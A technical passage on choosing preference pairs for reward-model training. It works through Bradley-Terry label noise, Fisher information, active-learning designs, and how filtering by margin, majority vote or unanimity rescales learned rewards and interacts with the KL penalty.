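The parameters change according to the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, not the loss itself. The variance of that slope is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a tie. The same quantity measures how much a label reveals about the reward difference, so although the lower variance of clear pairs seems like a better argument for keeping them, their labels are also less informative.

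### Does the Preference Difference measure clarity?

The Preference Difference is an absolute value, so it does not depend on which response the annotator chose. A pair with a margin of $-3$ gets the same score as one with a margin of $+3$, although the reward model gives the label on the $-3$ pair a probability of only 0.05. The squared error on that pair, as Lin and colleagues measure it, is 8.2, about a hundred times the largest value possible when the label agrees with the reward model. A filter meant to minimise the error would remove such pairs first, but this one keeps them. Deng and colleagues used signed margins instead and found that the most positive and most negative pairs had opposite effects on the trained model.

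The Preference Difference is also a rough guide to how a judge will answer. When GPT-4 labelled 512 pairs 12 times each, its answers split between 6–6 and 9–3 on nearly 40% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by Preference Difference. On the rest of that fifth, it gave the same answer at least ten times out of twelve. Random answers would be that consistent only about 4% of the time, so GPT-4 had a stable preference on most of the pairs that the reward model scored as nearly equal. Some of that stability may come from GPT-4's fixed biases, but a small score difference can also mean that the reward model has missed a difference between the responses.

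### How labelling errors shrink rewards

Deng and colleagues instead consider errors in the judgement that produced the labels. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum, with weights $\omega^*$, of fixed features of the response, such as the outputs of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The labels follow a distorted reward difference $d+\zeta$, where $d$ is the true difference in favour of the better response and $\zeta$ is an error from outside the model, caused for example by human mistakes or a flawed reward model used for labelling.

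The average probability of preferring the better response is then $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(d+\zeta)]$. For positive inputs the logistic curve bends downwards, so an error that raises the difference adds less to the probability than an equal error in the other direction takes away. If the errors average zero and are small compared with $d$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(d+\zeta)] \le \sigma(d)$$

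Suppose $d$ is 2 and $\zeta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The distorted differences are 3 and 1, which give preference probabilities of 0.95 and 0.73. Their average is 0.84, below the 0.88 that a difference of 2 implies. A reward model that fits this average will learn a difference of 1.67.

The same happens on every pair, so the reward model fits the labels better with smaller weights than $\omega^*$. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. If the errors are much larger than the true reward, the labels become nearly random and the best-fitting weights approach zero.

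When errors are small relative to the margin, $d+\zeta$ stays on the part of the curve that bends downwards. Symmetric errors shrink the learned difference even when they are large, but lopsided errors may not. If $d$ is 1, and $\zeta$ is $+2$ for 90% of labels and $-18$ for the other 10%, the errors average zero. The average preference probability is then 0.86, rather than the 0.73 it would be without errors, and the learned difference grows from 1 to 1.79. This is an extreme case, but errors are least likely to be small relative to the margin on close pairs, which developers following the argument would drop.

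The size of the shrinkage is easy to estimate for normally distributed errors. Epidemiologists face the same problem when communities differ in ways they haven't measured, and *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses an approximation that Zeger and colleagues developed. If the errors have variance $s^2$, averaging over them divides the coefficients by about

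$$\sqrt{1+0.346\,s^2}$$

A standard deviation of 1 leaves 86% of each coefficient, and a standard deviation of 2 leaves 65%.

Dividing every coefficient by the same number shrinks the rewards but doesn't change which response scores higher, and a developer can undo the shrinkage by lowering $\beta$. Uniform shrinkage is therefore a weak reason to discard data. Errors that are larger for some kinds of prompt or response than for others are more serious, because they shrink the rewards unevenly and can change the ranking.

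Some shrinkage may even be correct. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula to annotators misjudging the two rewards. On that reading, the formula already includes annotator error, and $\zeta$ adds more. If $\zeta$ instead reflects lasting differences in taste between annotators, the smaller learned difference accurately describes the population.

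### How selection inflates them again

Deng and colleagues give two reasons why selecting pairs with large margins counteracts the shrinkage. One is that clear pairs are harder to reverse, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large margins. An error of $-1$ lowers the preference probability from 0.98 to 0.95 when the true difference is 4, but from 0.62 to 0.38 when it is 0.5.

The other reason is that a developer who selects on $d+\zeta$ tends to pick pairs with positive error. In the earlier example, every pair had a true difference of 2, but the labelling judge perceived 3 on half of them and 1 on the other half. If the developer keeps only pairs with a perceived difference above 2, every remaining label comes from a distorted difference of 3. The reward model then learns 3, whereas the true difference is 2 and the full dataset gave 1.67. Deng and colleagues call this parameter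 inflation.

The two effects do not necessarily cancel. In this example, the unfiltered estimate is too low by 0.33 and the filtered estimate is too high by 1. The result depends on the threshold and the size of the errors, neither of which is specified by the theory.

The second reason also requires the margin used for selection to contain the same error as the labels. In practice, Deng and colleagues compute margins with other models, including a small one they train with DPO on 2,000 pairs. If those models' errors are independent of the labelling errors, selection still finds clearer pairs, but it no longer favours pairs with a positive $\zeta$.

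### Rewards without a limit

The weights can inflate without limit when the selected data are separable, meaning that some set of weights scores every chosen response above its rejected partner. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so scaling them up further always improves the fit.

Filtering makes separability much more likely. If a developer keeps only pairs with positive margins under some linear scorer, that scorer's own weights separate the remaining data. A new reward model that uses the same features can therefore scale up its scores indefinitely. Contrary labels would normally prevent this, but the filter has removed them. Deng and colleagues warn that regularisation or early stopping is essential in this case.

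Deng and colleagues trained models with DPO on 6,000 high-margin pairs for two epochs, with $\beta$ at 0.01. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than ten percentage points. For Mistral, the log-probability of chosen responses dropped from $-400$ to $-1{,}400$, and that of rejected responses from $-600$ to $-4{,}600$. The average margin, scaled by $\beta$, grew from 0 to about 30, far more than any realistic preference probability would justify. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the low $\beta$. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented it.

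### Clear choices need less accurate rewards

Another theoretical result favours clear preferences, though it isn't about filtering. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) study regret, the true reward lost by always picking the response that the reward model ranks first. They prove that regret is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the reward estimates. The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the best response only narrowly beats an alternative on fewer prompts.

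Ignoring constants, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 for $\alpha = 0$ and 0.03 for $\alpha = 0.5$, and it approaches 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If the best response scores far above the others, a modest error in the scores won't change which response ranks first.

This condition describes the responses a policy has to choose among. Deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't move those responses further apart, so it doesn't give the developer the better guarantee.

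In a simulation, Luo and colleagues also replaced the true preference probability of 10% to 80% of pairs with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of replaced pairs, and they take this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. But the replaced pairs included many with a clear true preference, so the simulation shows the harm from corrupted labels, not from responses that are close in quality. They also didn't test whether removing the corrupted pairs would help.

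### Mislabelling in close pairs

The remaining argument for keeping clear pairs is that labels on close pairs are more often wrong. Sun and colleagues state a general version, in which annotators become more likely to identify the better response as the reward difference grows. Under Bradley-Terry, which is a special case, wrong labels cause no systematic error because the loss accounts for how often they occur. The argument therefore justifies dropping close pairs only if annotators make more mistakes on them than Bradley-Terry predicts.

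*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) argues that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences than strong ones. It doesn't measure the error rate, but its dataset shows a tilt toward the second response that may reflect such errors. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the second response won 41.6% of pairs while the first won 36.5%. The second response won 56% of the slight preferences (18.5% of all pairs, against 14.8% for the first) but only 52% of the stronger ones.

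Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the preference for second responses. Stronger models may have written more of them, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. If quality differences are roughly bell-shaped, a small quality advantage for the second response should produce a larger imbalance among strong preferences than among slight ones. The imbalance is instead larger among slight preferences, which points towards position bias. Such a bias matters most when the responses are otherwise close in quality. Adding 0.2 to the second response's reward raises its preference probability from 0.50 to 0.55 when the rewards are equal, but only from 0.982 to 0.985 when its reward is already 4 higher.

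The harm from these errors depends on whether they are random. If annotators flip 30% of labels at random on pairs with $p=0.6$, the observed preference probability falls to 0.54, and a developer needs about six times as many labels to learn the reward difference equally well. On average, the labels still favor the response with the higher reward.

Systematic errors don't average out. If annotators who can't decide between two responses tend to pick the longer one, thousands of close pairs will train the reward model to favour length. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this bias. Randomising the order of the responses cancels a position bias, but length bias has no such remedy. Dropping close pairs can improve the reward model if the bias harms it more than the correct labels on those pairs help it.

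## The mathematical case for keeping close pairs

Dropping close pairs also discards their correct labels, which reveal more about the reward difference than labels on clear pairs do. A developer can nearly always predict the annotator's answer on a very clear pair, and so learns little by paying for it. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity.

Let $d$ be the reward of response A minus that of response B, so that an annotator picks A with probability $p=\sigma(d)$. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

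$$y\log\sigma(d)+(1-y)\log\sigma(-d)$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $y-p$. This slope equals $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ with probability $1-p$, so it averages zero. The Fisher information is its variance:

$$I(d)=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

With $T$ labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly $1/\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)}$.

| Reward difference | $p$ | Fisher information per label | Standard error from 100 labels | Labels worth one label at a tie |
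|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.75 | 14 |

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with a very clear winner to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player's strength.

### From one pair to a reward model

A reward model has weights that all pairs share, so a label on one pair also helps to predict others. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$. The Fisher information about the weights is then a matrix:

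$$\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest for close pairs, but $z_i z_i^{\top}$ is largest for responses with very different features. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out that comparing two identical responses yields no information, even though they are a perfect tie. The most informative pairs have similar rewards for different reasons, such as a terse correct answer and a detailed one with a small mistake.

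Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that make estimates precise. A standard tool, the D-optimal design, maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the weights. But $p_i$ depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews ways around this. One is to start from a guess, collect some labels, update the estimates and choose again, a sequential approach known in machine learning as active learning.

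Shen and colleagues applied D-optimal selection to the last layer of a reward model and retrained the model after each batch of labels. In place of annotators, they used existing reward models to label responses from three language models to prompts from two datasets. For the same number of labels, D-optimal selection gave better results than picking the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to one half. It also beat picking the pairs with the largest predicted reward differences.

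### An active method with a guarantee

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed collection with as few labels as possible.

1. Label an initial batch that covers the feature space, and fit a first set of weights.
2. Treat every pair as unresolved, and set a tolerance of 1.
3. Divide the next batch of labels among the pairs so as to minimise the largest variance of any unresolved pair's estimated reward difference. Buy enough labels to bring the error of these estimates below the tolerance.
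4. Refit the weights on the new labels. A pair is resolved if its estimated difference exceeds the tolerance in size. Halve the tolerance and return to step 3 until every pair is resolved.
5. Collect fresh labels for all the pairs chosen in step 3, and train the final reward model on those. The error bound holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used for fitting.

Clear pairs drop out in the early rounds, which leaves most of the budget for close ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ the developer chooses, the final model ranks every pair correctly. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

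$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{d_z^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels each pair receives, $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting information per label, and $d_z$ is the pair's true reward difference. The numerator measures how uncertain the estimated difference is, and the denominator makes the same uncertainty count for more on a close pair. Zhao and Jun also prove that no equally reliable method can do much better, although the gap between their two bounds widens about sixfold when the largest reward difference rises from 2 to 4. Both results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

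Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle which response is better is proportional to $1/(p(1-p)d^2)$, so the close pair needs 79 times as many as each of the others. A common alternative criterion, which requires equal precision on every pair regardless of how close it is to a tie, would use about 56 times as many labels in total because the extra labels go to pairs that are already settled.

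Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler rule, which scores each pair by its error margin minus the size of its estimated difference and labels the pair with the highest score. A pair estimated at $3\pm2$ has a clear sign and scores $-1$, while one at $0.2\pm0.5$ scores $0.3$ and goes to an annotator first. On HH-RLHF, this rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods.

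Closeness alone is a poor criterion for choosing which pairs to label. In a synthetic test, Zhao and Jun created 60 clear pairs with varied features and 40 close pairs whose features all differed in the same direction. Always labelling the pair with the smallest estimated difference used most of the labelling budget on the 40 close pairs. This strategy left many of the clear pairs unresolved and did significantly worse than every other method, including random selection.

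### Is a near-tie worth resolving?

In the 100-pair example, the single close pair receives 44% of the labels, although ranking it wrongly would reduce the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun's goal gives that mistake the same weight as one on a clear pair. That goal suits a developer who wants a complete ranking, but not necessarily one who wants a policy that writes good responses.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead minimise the reward lost by picking the response that the model ranks first. They use only feature differences to choose all pairs before collecting any labels. With $k$ features and $T$ labels, the largest loss on any prompt is at most of order $k/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. They do not select for closeness, but this loses little information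 because they assume reward differences of at most 2, and a label at a difference of 2 still carries 42% as much information as one at a tie.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulates scoring a fixed set of 100 items by repeatedly choosing pairs with large $p(1-p)$ under the current scores. This took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Each item appeared in many comparisons, whereas a language model's response often appears in only one.

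If the labels will train a policy directly, a developer may want pairs in which one response is clearly better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two active methods that prioritise pairs with large predicted quality gaps, based on the hypothesis that a language model learns from the difference in quality between two responses.

### Estimating the scale of the rewards

A tie reveals nothing about the overall scale of the rewards, because doubling a difference of zero leaves it at zero. Suppose a developer knows the rewards up to a common factor $c$, so that the true difference is $cd$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $c$, at $c=1$, is $(y-p)d$, and its variance is

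$$I(c)=d^2\,p(1-p)$$

This is the same expression as the sampling variance of the single-label loss, so it also peaks near $d=2.40$, and the labels that make the loss noisiest are the most useful for learning the scale.

The same calculation helps explain why Shen and colleagues recommend moderate reward differences. If two responses differ in a single feature, increasing the feature difference $z$ also increases the reward difference $d$. The information about the feature's weight is $z^2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $d = 2.40$.

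A developer might also want to estimate position bias, which adds a constant to the reward difference. Ties are the best pairs for measuring this bias alone. To estimate the bias and the scale together, the D-optimal design splits the labels equally between pairs with differences of $+1.54$ and $-1.54$, according to the logistic regression calculation in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015). This assumes that the bias is close to zero.

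### What label noise changes

So far the only randomness has come from the Bradley-Terry model. Now suppose that a known share $f$ of labels is also flipped at random, at the same rate on every pair. The chance of a label for A becomes $f+(1-2f)p$, and the Fisher information about $d$ becomes

$$I_f(d)=\frac{(1-2f)^2\,u^2}{f(1-f)+(1-2f)^2\,u},\qquad u=p(1-p)$$

This rises with $u$ for any flip rate below one half, so the maximum stays at a tie.

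| Reward difference | Information, no flips | Information, 10% flips | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 89% |

Uniform noise strengthens the case for close pairs. On a clear pair, the share of contrary labels indicates the size of the difference, and random flips far outnumber the few genuine contrary labels. With 10% flips, a label at a tie carries 81 times as much information as one at a difference of 4, compared with 14 times without flips. The best difference for estimating the scale also falls, from 2.40 to about 1.8.

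If labeling mistakes are concentrated in close pairs, those pairs can become less informative than clearer ones. When no labels are flipped at a reward difference of 2, a flip rate of 16% at a difference of 0.5 makes the two equally informative. If the flip rate at 0.5 is 40%, a label at a difference of 2 carries 12 times as much information as one at 0.5.

Even then, the noisy labels on close pairs help a little if the developer knows the flip rate and includes it in the model. Removing them can improve the estimates only if the model is wrong, for example because it has no separate term for annotators' bias towards longer answers.

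The training loss already allows for Bradley-Terry noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulated this kind of noise, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards for 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and pairing the responses without regard to reward. The labels went against the true ranking 33.6% of the time, so the average preference probability for the better response was about two thirds, which means many of the pairs were close.

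The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 labels and measured how much true reward the models gained by picking the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. With $M$ labels, the gain was linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, both with and without noise. Without noise, the linear fit explained 99% of the variation for models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. With noise, it explained 95% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one.

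These percentages describe the shape of the trend, not how much the noise reduced reward, and the study didn't test filtering. But the curve's flatness at the top suggests a reason to be cautious about filtering experiments. Cutting the dataset from 300,000 labels to 150,000 would lose only a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 labels, so a filter that discards half the pairs in a large dataset could look harmless even if it chose them at random.

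### Gradients on labelled pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) applies similar reasoning to pairs that already have labels. The method computes implicit margins with a model already trained on preferences and keeps the pairs with the smallest margins, typically 10% of the dataset.

There are two mathematical arguments for keeping close pairs. First, the DPO gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin, so among pairs with positive margins, those near zero get the most weight. Second, the entropy of the predicted label, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, peaks at a margin of zero, where the prediction is least certain. However, as the margin becomes more negative, the gradient weight rises while the entropy falls.

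| Implicit margin | Gradient weight | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a negative margin suggests a reversed preference, and they limit the gradient argument to margins of zero or more. But they rank pairs by signed margin, lowest first, so a pair at $-4$ comes before one at 0. If the scoring model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of pairs, the selected 10% will consist entirely of such pairs.

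Many of those labels could be mistakes. If the scoring model is accurate and annotators flip 10% of labels at random, 86% of the labels at a margin of $-4$ are flipped, compared with 15% at $-0.5$. If the scoring model is wrong instead, the same labels are especially valuable, but we can't tell which is the case from the margin alone.

The gradient argument also applies to the model being trained, but the margins used to score the pairs come from a different model. When DPO begins, the new policy's implicit margins are all zero, so every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5 regardless of its score.

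High entropy does not always make a label informative either. A model may predict 0.5 because it is sure the responses are equally good, or because it can't tell whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. The entropy is one bit in both cases, but the label provides no information about $p$ in the first and about 0.53 bits in the second. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) selects pairs by this information gain, measured as the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters. Models trained on Qi and colleagues' subsets did outperform those trained on subsets chosen by rival methods, so their rule may work for reasons other than the ones they give.

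### Choosing pairs to label and pairs to train on

Before a pair is labelled, the developer can't know which way the gradient will point. If the reward model's probabilities are right, the average squared slope of the loss is $p(1-p)$, so the expected gradient size and the Fisher information are both largest for ties, where $p = 1/2$. Once the label is known, a less probable label gives a larger slope, so selecting pairs with large slopes means selecting surprising labels.

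If 1,000 pairs all have a true reward difference of 2 and the scoring model estimates it correctly, about 881 labels will favour the better response, with a margin of $+2$, and 119 will favour the worse one, with a margin of $-2$. Keeping the 100 pairs with the lowest margins leaves only labels that favour the worse response, and a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the worse responses. Selecting by absolute margin avoids this because the absolute margin doesn't depend on the label.

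A developer can safely favour surprising labels by correcting for the selection afterwards. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) develops a way to do this for logistic regression. In the example, it would keep each surprising label with probability 0.88 and each expected one with probability 0.12, leaving about 105 of each. A model fitted to these labels would estimate a difference of 0, and adding back the scoring model's estimate of 2 gives the correct difference of 2. If the model is correct, and the initial estimates are sound and come from separate data, the final estimates have exactly twice the variance of estimates from the full dataset.

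Without such a correction, the information argument gives no reason to delete clear pairs that already have labels. Fisher information is never negative and adds up across independent labels, so under a correct model every deletion loses some. When computation is limited, clear pairs are the better ones to drop, because deleting a pair with a reward difference of 4 loses only 7% as much information about reward differences as deleting a tie.

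## How selection changes the scale and calibration of rewards

Deleting pairs because of their labels changes how often each response wins in the data that remain. Suppose annotators pick response A over B with probability $p=\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is A's reward minus B's. The developer keeps the pair with probability $a$ if the label favours A and $b$ if it favours B. Among the labels that survive, the odds in favour of A are

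$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

A Bradley-Terry reward model fits the logarithm of these odds, so it learns a difference of $d+\log(a/b)$ instead of $d$.

If the filter does not depend on the labels, $a$ equals $b$ and the learned difference stays the same. This holds for selection by absolute margin, provided the scorer has not memorised the labels of the pairs it scores. Keeping only labels that agree with a scorer sets $a$ or $b$ to zero, so the learned difference can grow without limit. Filtering by annotator agreement falls between these two cases.

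### Unanimity multiplies the reward difference

Suppose $k$ annotators label each pair independently, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree. Treat one annotator's label as the training label and the other $k-1$ as the filter. A label for A survives with probability $p^{k-1}$ and a label for B with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$, so the odds among the surviving labels are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}=e^{kd}$$

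The reward model therefore learns $kd$, which is $k$ times the true difference.

If each of three annotators independently prefers A with probability $p=0.8$, the true reward difference is $\log 4=1.39$. All three pick A with probability 0.512 and all three pick B with probability 0.008, so a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs keeps 52% of such pairs. Of those, 98.5% are labeled A, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 64=4.16$.

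Majority voting keeps every pair and trains on the label that at least two of the three annotators chose. A wins the vote with probability $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$, and the learned reward difference is 2.15.

The calculation assumes that the developer draws annotators at random for each pair. Any bias they share is part of $d$, so keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies it too. If annotators add 0.2 to the reward of the longer response, a reward model trained on pairs where three annotators agree adds 0.6. Differences in quality also triple, so the bias stays the same size relative to quality.

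### Majority voting stretches some differences more than others

| True difference | Share of pairs with three matching labels | Difference learned from unanimous pairs | Difference learned from majority labels | Majority stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 41% | 3 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1.39 | 52% | 4.16 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 69% | 6 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 95% | 12 | 6.95 | 1.74 |

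Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree triples every reward difference. This rule also keeps a much larger share of clear pairs than of close ones. A reward model flexible enough to represent the tripled rewards will still learn them, but less precisely for close pairs, because fewer of them remain.

Majority voting stretches large reward differences more than small ones. Near a tie, the probability that a majority of three annotators picks A, $3p^2-2p^3$, rises 1.5 times as fast as $p$, so the stretch is about 1.5. On a very clear pair, the majority is wrong only if at least two annotators are, which happens with probability of about $3(1-p)^2$. The learned difference is then roughly $2d-\log 3$, so the stretch approaches 2 as $d$ grows.

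Assigning one score to each response cannot reproduce this pattern. Suppose A's reward is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's. Majority labels imply a difference of 3.20 for each of these pairs and 6.95 between A and C, but the two smaller differences add up to only 6.40. The reward model can only approximate these differences, and the approximation it learns depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

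*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the average effect for logistic models, including Bradley-Terry. With $m$ annotators per item and normally distributed features, weights fitted to majority labels point in the right direction, but their length grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt m$. Training on all the individual labels recovers the right length and estimates the direction more precisely, with a variance that falls as $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt m$.

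That advantage depends on the logistic model being right. If annotators follow a different curve, a model trained on individual labels eventually stops improving as labels per item are added, whereas one trained on majority votes keeps improving. Cheng and colleagues also tested both methods on 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 labels per photograph. Training on all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than training on majority votes. On a larger image dataset, the methods barely differed because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Individual labels still did better on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement.

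### When the order changes too

Requiring unanimity or taking a majority vote doesn't change which response is preferred in any single pair, because odds above one stay above one. The ranking of all the responses also stays the same if annotators follow Bradley-Terry, but may change if they don't. Halpern and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry training, given enough data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, ranks responses by their average probability of beating a random alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Training on majority labels follows the Copeland rule instead, ranking responses by how many alternatives they beat by majority.

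Using the majority label from three annotators per pair can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. With individual labels, A wins an average of 65% of its comparisons and B wins 67.5%, so B ranks first. With majority labels, A's average is 71.6% and B's is 67.2%, so A ranks first. Both rankings are defensible, because most annotators prefer A to each alternative, but a much larger majority prefers B to C than prefers A to C.

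### Larger rewards weaken the penalty

The best penalised policy depends on the rewards only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by $k$ is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Training on tripled rewards with $\beta=0.3$ has the same optimum as training on the original rewards with $\beta=0.1$. DPO behaves the same way, because a pair's implicit margin now has to reach $kd$ instead of $d$. In both cases the developer can undo the change by multiplying $\beta$ by $k$.

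Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy then raises the average reward by $1/\beta=2$, at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)=2$ from the starting model. With tripled rewards, the average rises by 6 on the original scale and the divergence reaches 18, because the divergence grows with the square of $k$.

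Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scored of $N$ samples, has a divergence of about $\log N-1+1/N$. A divergence of 2 corresponds to the best of 19 samples, and a divergence of 18 to the best of about 180 million. A reward model has almost certainly not been trained on a response that exceptional, so its scores for such responses are unreliable.

Many developers rescale rewards before training, for instance by dividing them by their standard deviation. This removes a uniform scaling factor, such as the one from keeping only unanimously labeled pairs. It only partly corrects the distortion from majority voting, because large reward differences remain too large relative to small ones.

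The equivalence holds for the optimal policy, but training may not reach that policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, which repeatedly replace the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. In theory, $k$ rounds have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$. In the experiments, the two approaches reached similar learned rewards, but resets gave significantly higher true rewards.

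Comparing filtered and unfiltered data at a single $\beta$ therefore mixes two effects. The filtered data may produce a better ranking of responses or may just weaken the penalty. Tuning $\beta$ for each dataset helps to separate the two.

### When the order of responses is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which would make the scale of its rewards unimportant. They call this property order consistency, meaning that the learned and true reward differences between any two responses have the same sign. Any increasing transformation of the true reward is order consistent, including one that gives badly wrong preference probabilities.

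Order consistency is enough for best-of-N, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which response scores highest. Penalised optimisation also depends on the size of the reward differences. Suppose a starting model gives a flawed response once in 1,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above the other responses and scores all the others equally. With $\beta=1$, the best penalised policy gives the flawed response 0.7% of the time. If selection triples the rewards, that rises to 29%. Best-of-16 picks the flawed response whenever it is among the samples, which happens 1.6% of the time at either scale.

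The larger reward scale is dangerous because it magnifies the effect of the remaining ranking errors on the policy. If the ranking had been perfect, larger rewards would have moved the policy towards better responses.

Sun and colleagues tested their approach in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. They compared Bradley-Terry with classifiers that predict whether a single response was a chosen or a rejected one. The classifiers held up better as labels became noisier, while Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The researchers judged every reward model by best-of-500, partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute, but best-of-500 cannot detect a problem with scale.

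Their noise experiments are relevant to unanimity, however. They simulated better annotators by multiplying the reward difference inside the logistic function, and a factor of 3 gives the same label probabilities as three unanimous annotators with a factor of 1. With 40,000 pairs in every condition, less noisy labels gave better results. A real unanimity filter would need at least three times as many annotations for the same number of pairs, and would keep few pairs with similar rewards.

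### Measuring accuracy, calibration and spread

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the label favours. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where a well-calibrated model predicts 0.8, about 80% of labels favour the predicted response. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its observed frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded as 0 or 1, so both poor calibration and uninformative predictions increase it.

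The table applies these measures to a dataset in which every pair has $p=0.8$, using fresh, unfiltered labels for testing.

| Training labels | Predicted probability | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 80% | 0.096 | 0.169 | 0.54 |
| Three unanimous | 0.985 | 80% | 0.185 | 0.194 | 0.85 |

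Accuracy is the same in every row, but the reward model trained on unanimous pairs has a higher loss than a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair, which would have a loss of 0.69.

If the developer also filters the test set for unanimity, all three reward models reach 98.5% accuracy, and the one trained on unanimous pairs appears perfectly calibrated. Comparisons between filters therefore need a common, unfiltered test set.

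One label per test pair is enough to estimate calibration error, because each bin pools many pairs. But pooling can hide errors that cancel out. A model that predicts 0.75 for two equally common groups of pairs looks calibrated even if the true probabilities are 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Checking individual probabilities requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack. For this reason, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about 110,000 annotations.

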